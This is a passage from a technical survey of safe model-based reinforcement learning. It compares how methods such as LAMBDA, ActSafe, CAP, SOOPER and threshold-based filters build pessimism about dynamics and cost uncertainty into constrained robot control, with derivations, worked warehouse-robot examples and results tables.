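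Bootstrapping happens often because the targets blend simulated returns of different lengths. With LAMBDA's settings, roughly half the weight at the first step goes to returns that switch to the critic's estimate before the sequence ends. Even if every target used the full 15 steps, an excess of $x$ at each switch would add up to about $14x$ at the cost discount of 0.995. This sum may count the same uncertainty more than once.

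The maximum also reflects chance, because the policy and the world model are both random and two sequences from the same model can have different costs. LAMBDA draws one sequence per model from each starting state. The simulation budget confirms this: 1,600 starting states, five models, 15 steps and 100 updates make exactly the 12 million simulated steps that As and colleagues report per real episode. Suppose the agent has learned the dynamics perfectly and all five models are identical, but the cost of a sequence varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 4. If costs are normally distributed, the largest of five runs is on average 4.7 above the mean. The agent would overestimate the expected cost by that amount on average, and more data wouldn't reduce the excess. Averaging 16 sequences per model before taking the maximum would cut it to about 1.2.

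Five samples are also few for estimating a worst case. If the posterior is exactly right and chance doesn't affect the costs, the true model is like a sixth draw from the same distribution. Even for a policy fixed in advance, it has a one in six chance of giving a higher cost than all five samples. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 19 samples. LAMBDA does draw new models at every update, so the policy can't overfit to one set of five.

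As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on SG6, a set of six Safety Gym tasks in which simulated robots move to goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding obstacles. The cost budget was 25 per 1,000-step episode. The training figures below are their average cost per step multiplied by 1,000.

| Task | Cost per episode after training | Cost per 1,000 steps during training |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 11.2 | 34 |
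| PointGoal2 | 9.1 | 43 |
| CarGoal1 | 23.1 | 36 |
| PointPush1 | 21.4 | 17 |
| PointButton1 | 21.7 | 38 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 11.4 | 46 |

LAMBDA's trained policies met the cost budget in all six tasks. CPO, a constrained method that learns without a simulator, exceeded it in all six, and two other simulator-free methods, which used Lagrange multipliers, exceeded it in two and three tasks respectively. During training, LAMBDA's average cost was over budget in five of the six tasks, so the pessimism that produced safe final policies did not make the learning itself safe. As and colleagues acknowledge this as an open problem. LAMBDA's total cost over training was still much lower than that of the other methods, because it learned from one or two million real steps while they used at least ten million.

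LAMBDA's average reward across the six tasks, relative to an unconstrained agent's, was 1.53, compared with 0.70 for CPO. The lead comes from DoggoGoal1, a walking-robot task on which LAMBDA scored 5.4 and CPO scored below zero. On the other five tasks, CPO averaged 0.98 and LAMBDA 0.75, though CPO exceeded the cost budget on each of them. LAMBDA almost entirely failed to push the box in PointPush1, but pessimism doesn't seem to be the reason, because a version with no safety term also failed. The box hid the goal from the camera, and LAMBDA solved the task once As and colleagues made the box partly transparent.

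Appendix G of the paper compares LAMBDA with a version that averages over five sampled models. As and colleagues report that LAMBDA found safer policies with higher reward, and that the averaging version failed to solve PointButton1. This is limited evidence for pessimism about cost, because averaging also removed the optimism about reward and the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

### Taking the worst prediction at each step

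An earlier planner skips the cost critic and the policy network altogether. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, choose actions by searching over short action sequences in an ensemble of four or five dynamics networks. The planner carries out the first action of the best sequence it finds, observes the result and plans again. It scores a sequence of $H=8$ actions by

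$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma_c^{\,t}\ \max_{b}\ \hat c\big(s^{b}_{t+1}\big),\qquad s^{b}_{t+1}=f_b\big(s^{b}_t,a_t\big),$$

where $b$ numbers the ensemble members and $\gamma_c=0.4$ is a discount for cost. Each member simulates its own trajectory from the current state. At every step the planner looks across the trajectories, takes the highest predicted cost, and adds it to the total. It averages reward over the members, so it has no optimism to match its pessimism.

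The formula is stricter than the paper's description of it as the worst case among all sampled routes, which could suggest that the planner keeps only the highest-cost trajectory. If one member predicts that the robot is in the lane only at step 3 and another predicts this only at step 5, the score includes both violations, even though each trajectory has only one. The rule also differs from an adversary that switches models during a run, because each member continues from its own last prediction. Suppose one member predicts that the robot drifts to the edge of the lane, and another predicts that a robot starting from that edge slides in. A switching adversary would find this violation, but the planner never simulates it.

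Liu and colleagues require zero predicted violations, so using the costliest trajectory or the step-by-step maximum makes no difference to which sequences count as safe. Both totals are zero exactly when no member predicts a violation. The choice matters only when every candidate sequence is unsafe and the planner has to rank them. The ranking then depends mostly on the first two steps, which account for 84% of the possible score because of the steep discount.

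The ensemble members are deterministic and each gives one trajectory per action sequence, so chance doesn't affect this maximum as it does in LAMBDA. The planner ignores everything after step 8. As and colleagues put a planner of this type into LAMBDA's world model and found that it performed considerably worse than LAMBDA, which they attributed to its lack of critics. When no goal was in view, LAMBDA's trained policy typically turned the robot until one appeared, but they believed the planner failed to find the goal.

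The search starts from 500 random action sequences. The planner keeps up to 12 of the safe sequences with the highest reward or, if none are safe, the 12 with the lowest cost score. It then draws new sequences similar to those it kept, and repeats this up to about eight times. Liu and colleagues compared this robust planner with two that subtracted a large multiple of predicted cost from reward instead of rejecting unsafe sequences. In the first 10,000 training steps on Safety Gym's PointGoal1, the robust planner had 16 violations, against 184 and 169 for the others. On PointGoal2, which has more obstacles, it had 231, against 746 and 601. Its reward was slightly lower.

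These results are more direct evidence for rejecting unsafe plans than for worst-case prediction, because all three planners used the same ensemble and sampled trajectories in the same way. This fits Liu and colleagues' explanation that, near a hazard, most of the high-scoring sequences may be unsafe, and a planner that only penalises them still centres its next round of candidates on them.

### From ActSafe to the methods of 2025 and 2026

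*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) relies on the worst-case cost to prove safety during learning. Its idealised algorithm intersects each new plausible set with all the earlier ones, so a model that the data once ruled out can't return. The algorithm starts from a collection of policies known to be safe. It adds a new policy only if, for some policy already in the collection, the worst-case cost plus the largest extra cost that switching to the new policy could cause is within budget. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every episode stays within budget. The proof assumes that the cost function is known and that the dynamics satisfy a specific smoothness condition.

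Pessimism alone would limit such an agent to its initial policies. ActSafe therefore uses its first episodes to run the safe policies whose trajectories are most uncertain, which shrinks the plausible set and lowers the worst-case cost of nearby policies. The theorem requires a very large number of these exploratory episodes. The number grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64.

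ActSafe also provides a more direct test of pessimism than the LAMBDA comparison. As and colleagues ran the algorithm with and without pessimism for ten episodes on two small control tasks, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. Unlike the version that planned with the nominal model alone, the pessimistic version incurred no cost while learning, but it ended with lower reward. The researchers approximated the worst case with methods from MOPO, which penalizes model uncertainty at each step, rather than computing a literal maximum.

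On camera-based Safety Gym tasks, ActSafe had far lower costs than LAMBDA and slightly less reward. In this comparison, by As and colleagues, every method began with 200,000 steps of data collection in which violations didn't count. ActSafe also used an ensemble instead of SWAG, a different optimiser for the constraint, and deliberate exploration, so we can't attribute the improvement to its handling of the worst case alone.

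*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) also combines caution about safety with optimism about exploration. It requires each policy to satisfy the safety constraints under every model in the plausible set and to return the system to a known safe region. To decide where to explore, it plans with one optimistic model from the same set. If the real system departs significantly from that model's prediction, the agent learns something about the dynamics.

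In 2026, Wendl and colleagues limited the worst-case estimate to a fixed policy known in advance to be safe. Their method, SOOPER, computes a pessimistic cost value for that policy and switches to it early enough to stay within budget. The policy being optimised for reward does not have to satisfy a worst-case bound over its whole future, so the optimisation has less opportunity to exploit errors in the bound. SOOPER computes an upper bound on the fixed policy's worst-case cost by raising the cost of each step, rather than searching for the worst model.

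## Pessimism by adding dynamics uncertainty to each step's cost

An agent can avoid searching for the worst plausible model altogether. It simulates only the nominal model and raises the cost of each step by a multiple of the dynamics model's uncertainty at that step:

$$\hat J_c^{\,\mathrm{pen}}(\pi)=\hat{\mathbb E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(c(\hat s_t,a_t)+\kappa\,u(\hat s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

The function $u$ measures how uncertain the model is about the next state, and the weight $\kappa$ converts that uncertainty into units of cost. Suppose the nominal model predicts zero cost when the warehouse robot takes a wet corner, but the ensemble's predictions differ by 0.2 m. With $\kappa=10$ per metre, the penalised cost is $10 \times 0.2 = 2$. The penalised cost is still an ordinary cost function, so any constrained learning algorithm can use it without an adversary.

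The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't collect more data to correct its model. In 2020, Yu and colleagues' MOPO subtracted a multiple of the model's uncertainty from each step's reward to discourage the policy from going where data were sparse. Safe reinforcement learning adds the term to each step's cost instead. An agent whose penalised cost is well under the budget $d$ can then visit uncertain places without losing any reward, whereas MOPO's penalty reduces the reward at every uncertain step.

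Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, tested how such a term affects an agent that has no cost function. They took data from Cartpole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and removed every transition in which the pole leaned more than 6° to one side. They trained an ensemble on the rest and subtracted a multiple of the variance of its predictions from the reward during planning. Averaged over three runs, the penalty reduced both the time the agent spent in the missing region and the reward it earned. The agent avoided the region only because it was unfamiliar, and would presumably have avoided a harmless unfamiliar region too.

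### From a distance between models to a penalty

To find out how large the penalty must be, Ma and colleagues bound the dynamics term of the error identity, assuming a known cost function and an endless rollout. Their method is called CAP, for conservative and adaptive penalty. They work with the discounted occupancy $\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,a_t=a)$, the share of discounted time that a policy spends at each state and action. With $\rho$ for the true dynamics and $\hat\rho$ for the learned ones, the identity becomes

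$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}(\rho-\hat\rho)\,c=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\hat\rho\,\Delta .$$

Since the agent can't compute $\Delta$, they bound it with an integral probability metric, which considers a whole class of functions $\mathcal G$ instead of the unknown $V_c$:

$$d_{\mathcal G}(\hat P,P)=\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\big|\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat P}\,g(s')-\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}\,g(s')\big| .$$

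This is the largest difference between the two predictions in the average of any function in the class. Suppose that a constant $B$ is large enough for $V_c/B$ to belong to the class under every policy. Then $\Delta\le B\,d_{\mathcal G}$, and

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}(\rho-\hat\rho)\,c\;\le\;\frac{\gamma B}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\hat\rho\; d_{\mathcal G}(\hat P,P).$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is on both sides and cancels. Now let $u$ be any function that is at least $d_{\mathcal G}$ at every state and action. A policy that satisfies

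$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\hat\rho\,\big(c+\gamma B\,u\big)\le d$$

also has a true cost within the budget, so the theoretical weight is $\kappa=\gamma B$.

The function class determines how model error is measured. If the class contains every function with a slope of at most 1, the metric is the Wasserstein distance, which is 0.5 m for two noiseless predictions half a metre apart. The constant $B$ is then the steepest slope of the cost value, which the agent doesn't know. CAP's analysis instead uses all functions with values between −1 and 1. The metric then depends only on how much probability the model misplaces, so two noiseless predictions half a metre apart are as different as two at opposite ends of the warehouse. However, $B$ is easy to find for this class, because $B=C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is large enough if costs lie between 0 and $C_{\max}$, though this value puts another factor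 of $1/(1-\gamma)$ into the penalty.

When states and actions are few enough to count, Ma and colleagues compute $u$ from the number of recorded visits $n(s,a)$:

$$u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{4|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\delta}} ,$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Four times as many visits halve the penalty. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that meets the penalised constraint also meets the real one. To cover all $K$ episodes of training, they replace $\delta$ with $\delta/K$, which adds only $\ln K$ to the logarithm.

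Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this penalty is so conservative that there may be no policy that satisfies the constraint. In their test gridworld, the penalty at $\delta=0.05$ would still exceed 100 per step with 15,000 steps of data spread evenly over all states and actions, while the true cost of a step is at most 1.

### Letting real episodes set the weight

For practical use, Ma and colleagues replace the penalty with $\kappa/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ and adjust $\kappa$ after each episode:

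$$\kappa\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \kappa+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big).$$

Here $J_c(\pi)$ is the policy's real cost, which the paper estimates from a single episode in larger tasks, and $\alpha$ is a step size. The paper calls the rule proportional-integral control, but the formula has only the integral part, which accumulates past errors.

A Lagrange multiplier follows the same kind of rule, but it increases the weight on all predicted cost, whereas $\kappa$ raises the cost of uncertain steps only. If the model's prediction at a junction is wrong but $u$ is near zero there, no value of $\kappa$ will correct the estimate. The agent might still get back within budget by being more cautious elsewhere.

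The feedback rule does not preserve the guarantee, because it drives the measured cost towards the budget whether or not the penalised estimate is an upper bound on the true cost. It also raises $\kappa$ only after a real episode has exceeded the budget.

Ma and colleagues tested CAP on 100 random 8×8 gridworlds, in which each move had a 20% chance of slipping in a random direction. Training lasted 30 rounds of 500 steps each, and they solved for the policy exactly by linear programming. The last column gives the number of training policies that broke the constraint, averaged over the gridworlds.

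| Weight $\kappa$ | Return | Cost (limit 0.1) | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.494 | 0.098 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.454 | 0.089 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.468 | 0.091 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.468 | 0.094 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.097 | 10.2 |

The adaptive version had no violations in any of the 100 gridworlds, and its return was almost as high as without a penalty. With a fixed weight of 0.1, violations averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 2.5, which suggests that this weight avoided violations in most gridworlds but allowed many in a few.

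Ma and colleagues take the zero violations as confirmation of their theorem, but the theorem covers the count-based penalty, not the adaptive one. They also suggest that the average return is unusually high in the first round because the first policy may break the constraint, which is hard to reconcile with zero violations.

They then tried two larger tasks, using a learned cost model and a planner that searches over action sequences. In HalfCheetah, the cost is the running robot's speed, which also makes up most of its reward. In Car-Racing, the agent sees only images, each step in which a wheel skids has a cost of 1, and the limit is zero. Training lasted 100 episodes on HalfCheetah and 200 on Car-Racing, and the table shows how many episodes went over the limit.

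| Weight $\kappa$ | HalfCheetah return | Cost (limit 152) | Violations | Car-Racing return | Cost (limit 0) | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 |
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |

A fixed weight of 1 led to fewer training violations than the adaptive weight on both tasks, although Ma and colleagues credit the adaptive weight with far fewer violations. The adaptive weight's advantage was in reward. On HalfCheetah it earned a third more reward than the fixed weight of 1, with fewer than two violations in 100 episodes, and on Car-Racing the agents with the two largest fixed weights barely drove. Finding the right fixed weight would also take trial and error, and trying weights that are too small would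 cause violations.

On Car-Racing, the feedback rule can raise $\kappa$ but never lower it, because the cost limit is zero and measured cost is never below zero.

A penalty weight of 0.1 gave more reward and less cost than no penalty on both tasks. The mild penalty may have kept the planner where the model was accurate enough for it to find good actions, though Ma and colleagues don't test this.

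They also compared CAP with methods that learn without a simulator. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to a standard algorithm, learned to stand still on Car-Racing. On HalfCheetah, it reached about the same return and cost as CAP but needed ten times as many steps and had 108 violations in about 1,000 episodes.

### What the uncertainty term measures

CAP's derivation requires $u$ to bound the difference between the learned and the true dynamics, which is epistemic uncertainty. On HalfCheetah, however, Ma and colleagues use a measure from MOPO that reflects the networks' estimate of the noise rather than their disagreement. Each of the ensemble's five networks predicts a standard deviation for every dimension of the next state, and $u$ is the size of the largest of these five predictions.

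Suppose the warehouse robot's wheels slip on a worn patch of floor that it has crossed a thousand times. All five networks may predict the same mean position and the same standard deviation of 0.1 m. This penalty then remains however much data the robot collects, even though the networks' disagreement is zero. In an aisle where the robot has never driven, each network might predict a different outcome with a small standard deviation. The penalty would then be small, even though the model has little basis for its predictions there.

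The measure may have worked on HalfCheetah because the simulator has no noise in its dynamics, so a large predicted standard deviation partly reflects a poor fit. The feedback rule can also compensate for a badly scaled measure.

On Car-Racing, CAP uses ensemble disagreement, the variance among five predictions of the next internal state. Because the cost there is 0 or 1, the agent adds the uncertainty to the cost network's raw score and assigns the step a cost of 1 if the sum is above zero. The uncertainty therefore either raises a step's cost to that of a real skid or leaves it unchanged. The two tasks differ in both the measure of uncertainty and how it enters the cost, so the results can't show which measure is better.

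Kim, Mun and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics*, compared two measures directly, though as a reward for exploring. One draws a sample from each network's predicted distribution and takes the variance of the samples, which mixes noise with disagreement. The other, the Jensen–Rényi divergence, tries to remove the noise:

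$$D=H\Big(\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}p_b\Big)-\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}H(p_b),$$

where $B$ is now the number of networks, $p_b$ is the next-state distribution predicted by network $b$, and $H$ is Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same distribution, $D$ is zero however noisy that distribution is.

In a simulator, an off-road vehicle explored an open area for 30 seconds at a time, and Kim and colleagues retrained the model after each run. They tested the models on a race track. The models trained with the divergence improved steadily and completed the most laps. Those trained with sampled variance improved at first but got worse after about 100 iterations. Kim and colleagues suggest that the variance kept drawing the vehicle back to ordinary, noisy driving that it had already recorded. If so, a penalty based on variance should wrongly keep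 an agent away from places that are noisy but well understood.

Kim and colleagues deliberately went back to sampled variance when they deployed the vehicle, because they wanted the vehicle to avoid unpredictable ground, whatever made it unpredictable. This aim is reasonable, but it differs from keeping expected cost within a budget.

The divergence would also have a drawback as a penalty, because with five networks it can't exceed $\ln 5\approx1.6$. Once the predictions are far apart relative to the noise, further disagreement would add almost nothing to the penalty.

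A measure can also combine errors from several steps. Radic Webster and Flach follow each sampled network through a whole rollout and measure how far the trajectories have spread at each step. An early disagreement affects the spread at every later step, whereas the error identity includes each one-step error only once. They divide the spread at each step and in each state dimension by its typical size there, which keeps later steps from dominating and puts metres and radians on a common scale.

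### A weight derived from the noise

SOOPER derives the penalty's weight for continuous states. In Lemma 2, Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a fixed policy $\hat\pi$ has a worst-case cost value of at most

$$\bar V_c^{\hat\pi}(s)\le\mathbb E_{\mu_n}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda_{\text{pess}}\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],$$

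$$\lambda_{\text{pess}}=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt m)\,\beta_N}{\sigma}.$$

The expectation is taken under the nominal model $\mu_n$. The state has $m$ dimensions, and $\beta_N$ is the width of the confidence bounds over $N$ episodes. $\bar C$ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and a constant from the assumptions about the dynamics. The $\sigma$ in the denominator is the standard deviation of the noise $\omega_t$ in the true dynamics, while $\sigma_n$ is the model's epistemic uncertainty.

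The formula follows from the error identity with the worst plausible model in place of the true dynamics. At each step, a plausible model and the nominal one predict different distributions for the next state. The future cost after that step is at most $\bar C/(1-\gamma)$, which one step of discounting reduces to $\bar C\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The remaining factor bounds how different the two distributions are. Both are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and if their centres are a distance $x$ apart, the probability that differs between them is at most $x/\sigma$. The proof bounds $x$ by $(1+\sqrt m)\,\beta_N\|\sigma_n\|$, which is somewhat loose.

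More noise in how the state changes, as opposed to sensor noise, therefore means a smaller penalty. Suppose the warehouse robot's stopping point varies randomly by 10 cm. Two models whose predictions differ by 1 cm then predict almost the same range of stopping points, and so almost the same average future cost, even if the cost jumps at the edge of the pedestrian lane. If the stopping point varies by only 1 mm, their predicted ranges barely overlap, and one of them could be in the lane.

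With $\gamma=0.99$, four state dimensions, $\beta_N=2$, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\bar C=1$,

$$\lambda_{\text{pess}}=1\times99\times\frac{3\times2}{0.1}=5{,}940 .$$

An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add 5.94 to a step whose true cost is at most 1, and halving the noise would double the weight.

In practice, Wendl and colleagues use ensemble disagreement as $\sigma_n$ and treat the weight as a hyperparameter. The guarantee may not hold if the weight is smaller than the one used in the proof.

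### Falling back before the budget runs out

SOOPER applies this penalised estimate to a cautious policy $\hat\pi$ that the agent has from the start, trained in a simulator or on recorded data. A second policy $\pi_n$ learns to earn reward and proposes the actions. Before each action, the agent computes

$$\Phi_t=\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c(s_\tau,a_\tau)+\gamma^t Q_n(s_t,a_t),$$

where $Q_n$ is the penalised cost of taking the proposed action and following $\hat\pi$ from then on. If $\Phi_t<d$, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it switches to $\hat\pi$, and the safety proof assumes that it stays with $\hat\pi$ for the rest of the episode.

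Suppose the warehouse robot has a budget of 25 and has already incurred a discounted cost of 15. If taking a shortcut and then driving cautiously has a discounted penalised cost of 8, the total is 23 and the robot can take the shortcut. If that cost is 11, the total is 26, which is over budget, so the cautious policy takes over. The robot can enter places that the cautious policy would avoid, as long as it has enough budget left to recover.

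The agent trains $\pi_n$ in simulation without a cost constraint. Each rollout ends where the fallback rule would trigger, and the policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that $\hat\pi$ would earn from there. The policy improves by finding actions that earn more without triggering the rule. The agent also adds a multiple of $\|\sigma_n\|$ to the reward, which encourages the policy to explore where uncertainty raises the fallback's estimated cost and to collect the data needed to reduce that uncertainty.

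Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, expected cost stays within budget in every episode. They also prove that the total reward lost relative to the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The main proof assumes a known cost function and a policy that is safe under every model consistent with the agent's initial knowledge. An appendix relaxes the assumption that the cost function is known.

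The main experiments tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car. The cautious policies were trained under altered dynamics, then each method continued learning under the true ones. SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training on all five tasks, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of any other method that did so.

The method was also trained directly on a remote-controlled car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with the controller running at 60 Hz. Over five runs, it earned roughly twice the cautious policy's reward and stayed within budget throughout. These results depend on both the cautious policy's quality and the penalty.

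The ablations in Appendix D separate some of these effects:

- **Penalty weight.** On a task of swinging up a pole on a cart, larger weights made the agent satisfy the constraint more consistently, while smaller ones gave higher reward.
- **Ending rollouts early.** Without this feature, the agent had no signal during training that it was triggering the fallback, and it continued to incur high costs on the two tasks tested.
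- **Cautious policy.** Three versions with different levels of caution all kept the agent within budget on a navigation task. On a version with a smaller goal, a fallback that simply braked was also safe, but the agent learned more slowly.
- **Noise.** The agent stayed within budget on all five tasks when uniform noise changed each action by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, although the theory assumes Gaussian noise added to the state.

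Wendl and colleagues trained the cautious policies for the simulated tasks with SPiDR, a 2025 method by As, Qu and colleagues for moving policies from simulation to real robots. It runs simulators with randomly varied physical parameters, such as the length of a pole or the strength of a motor, and raises the cost of each step according to how much their next-state predictions disagree. The formula resembles the ensemble penalty, but the uncertainty comes from the range of parameters the designer chose, so collecting data won't shrink it unless someone narrows the range. If the designer varies friction but not the robot's weight, the penalty won't reflect errors in the weight.

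The race-car task was a harder test of this approach because the training simulator didn't model the interaction between tyres and ground. SOOPER still stayed within budget, but its run-time fallback was also active, so the result doesn't show that SPiDR's penalty is enough on its own.

### Ending rollouts where the model is uncertain

An agent can also end a simulated rollout when uncertainty crosses a threshold, but it must then assign a cost to the region beyond. If costs are non-negative and the rollout just stops, the unknown region adds nothing to the estimated cost, so a policy could lower that estimate by heading there. Radic Webster and Flach report that MOReL, an offline method (Kidambi et al., 2020), avoids the corresponding problem for reward by sending the agent to a heavily penalised final state.

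A penalty adds up small uncertainties that a threshold ignores. Suppose the threshold is 0.10 and the penalty has a weight of 1. A rollout with 200 steps at an uncertainty of 0.09 never crosses the threshold, but the penalty adds 18 to its undiscounted cost. A single step at 0.11 ends the rollout under the threshold, while the penalty adds only 0.11. Unlike the threshold, the penalty therefore lets the agent take a few uncertain steps when doing so reduces other costs by more.

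Kim and colleagues tested both penalties on a simulated off-road course with bumps and rough ground, again measuring uncertainty as sampled variance. A planner that ignored uncertainty drove over large bumps and eventually overturned the vehicle. A planner with a proportional penalty chose smoother ground in places but still drove over the largest bump. When they added a penalty as large as the one for a collision wherever uncertainty exceeded 0.15, the vehicle slowed down and went around the bump. Its peak roll acceleration was 18.4 rad/s², compared with 34.0 for the proportional penalty alone and 30.7 for no penalty. They tried only one weight for the proportional penalty, so a larger weight might have had the same effect.

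Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, build a whole safety method on a threshold. They call a state and action sufficiently certain if the epistemic part of the model's prediction, measured by its entropy, is below a fixed value. They then train a filter that changes unsafe proposed actions to the nearest acceptable ones. In simulation, the filter earns 1 for each step that is both safe and sufficiently certain. On leaving that region it receives $-1/(1-\gamma)$ and the rollout ends. A rollout that earns 1 for $k$ steps before leaving therefore has the value

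$$\frac{1-2\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, this is −100 for leaving immediately, about zero for leaving after 69 steps, and close to 100 for staying in much longer. Entering a region where the model is too uncertain is exactly as bad as a known failure, so uncertainty doesn't have to be converted into cost. A separate term discourages the filter from restricting actions more than necessary. After each round of real driving or walking, the agent retrains the model, and the region where the model is sufficiently certain can grow.

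Over ten runs each on a cart-and-pole task and a walking robot, the method reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with PPO-Lagrangian, another learned filter, and a model-based method with no safety mechanism. On the cart-and-pole task it had at most one failure per run. None of the comparison methods used an uncertainty penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether a threshold works better than a penalty.

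The method also needs initial data from the real system, and its filter is only as reliable as the model is inside the region the method treats as certain. On the walking robot, whose state has 17 dimensions, performance started high but stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues take this as a sign that the method doesn't expand the certain region efficiently when the state has many dimensions.

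## Pessimism about the learned cost function

Penalties on dynamics uncertainty account for the agent's uncertainty about which state it will reach, but not for its uncertainty about the cost of being in that state. This is enough when the cost function is known. For example, if the warehouse robot has to stay below 1 m/s and its state includes its speed, the designer can define the cost as 1 above the limit and 0 below it. The agent may still predict the wrong cost for a step, but only because it predicted the wrong speed, and the dynamics margin covers that error. The cost-model term of the error identity is then zero, so adding a margin for it would sacrifice reward without any benefit.

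Whether the cost is known in this sense depends on what the agent observes. In Safety Gym's PointGoal tasks, the robot incurs a cost for hitting a vase, making one move too fast or entering a hazard zone. The rule is short, but applying it requires knowing the position of every vase and hazard. The agent that As and colleagues trained saw only 64×64-pixel camera images, so it had to learn the cost from labelled experience. Liu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose designers can easily collect accident records but can't specify which images show an unsafe situation.

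According to As and colleagues, an agent given the mapping from states to costs might be able to learn to satisfy its constraint from simulated experience alone, without ever breaking it in reality. They leave open how to build that knowledge into a world model, whose internal states aren't labelled with quantities such as "distance to the nearest vase".

### An upper bound on each step's cost

When the agent has to learn the cost, it can treat the cost model as it treats the dynamics model, with a best guess $\mu_n^c$ and an epistemic uncertainty $\sigma_n^c$. The pessimistic cost of a step is the upper end of the confidence interval:

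$$\tilde c(s,a)=\mu_n^c(s,a)+\beta_n\,\sigma_n^c(s,a).$$

If the model predicts a cost of 0.05 at a junction with an uncertainty of 0.02, and $\beta_n=2$, the agent plans with 0.09.

Wendl and colleagues add this term to SOOPER's dynamics penalty in Appendix C of their paper, which drops the main analysis's assumption of a known cost. The argument is short. Their earlier result bounds the fixed policy's worst-case cost by the nominal model's total of $c+\lambda_{\text{pess}}\|\sigma_n\|$. If the cost model is well-calibrated, the true cost $c$ is at most $\tilde c$ at every state and action, including the simulated ones. Replacing $c$ with $\tilde c$ can then only raise the total:

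$$\bar V_c^{\hat\pi}(s)\le\mathbb E_{\mu_n}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\mu_n^c+\beta_n\sigma_n^c+\lambda_{\text{pess}}\|\sigma_n\|\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

The two uncertainty terms have very different weights. In the earlier numerical example, $\lambda_{\text{pess}}$ was 5,940 and $\beta_n$ was 2. A wrong cost prediction affects the total cost only at the step where it occurs, but a wrong next state can change the cost of every later step.

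Even a small cost margin adds up if it applies at every step. A budget of 25 over 1,000 steps allows an average of 0.025 per step, so a margin of $\beta_n\sigma_n^c=0.025$ at every step would use the whole budget even if the agent did nothing unsafe.

The guarantee also requires the cost to be Lipschitz in the state, which Wendl and colleagues assume throughout. This means that a small change in state can change the cost only a little. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the pedestrian lane isn't Lipschitz. One workaround is to define $c(s,a)$ as the probability that the step ends in the lane. Random variation in where the robot stops smooths that probability, but the smaller the variation, the more steeply the probability changes at the edge and the more data the model needs there.

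### One weight or two

The two uncertainty terms cover different errors. On a wet corner, the robot may correctly predict the cost of every spot on the floor but not which spot it will reach. If the floor is dry but has an unfamiliar marking, the robot may predict exactly where it will stop but not whether it's allowed to be there. The error identity has a separate term for each, so adding the two margins doesn't count the same error twice.

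Wendl and colleagues also give a more compact bound. They join the dynamics and cost uncertainties into one vector, $\sigma_n^{f,c}$, and use

$$\beta_n\sigma_n^c+\lambda_{\text{pess}}\|\sigma_n\|\le(\lambda_{\text{pess}}+\beta_n)\,\|\sigma_n^{f,c}\|.$$

This holds because neither part of a vector can be longer than the whole. It's still a valid upper bound, but it gives uncertainty about the cost a weight meant for uncertainty about the dynamics. With the same numbers as before, the added cost per step is:

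| Situation | $\lVert\sigma_n\rVert$ | $\sigma_n^c$ | Two weights | One joint weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet corner, familiar costs | 0.001 | 0 | 5.94 | 5.94 |
| Unfamiliar marking, familiar motion | 0 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 594 |
| Both | 0.001 | 0.1 | 6.14 | 594 |

The joint form gives a penalty of 594 for uncertainty about a cost that can't exceed 1. The penalty also depends on the units. If the robot records its state in millimetres instead of metres and $\bar C$ stays at 1, the dynamics weight falls to 5.94 while $\|\sigma_n\|$ grows a thousandfold. The penalties with two weights don't change, but the joint penalty for the unfamiliar marking drops from 594 to 0.79.

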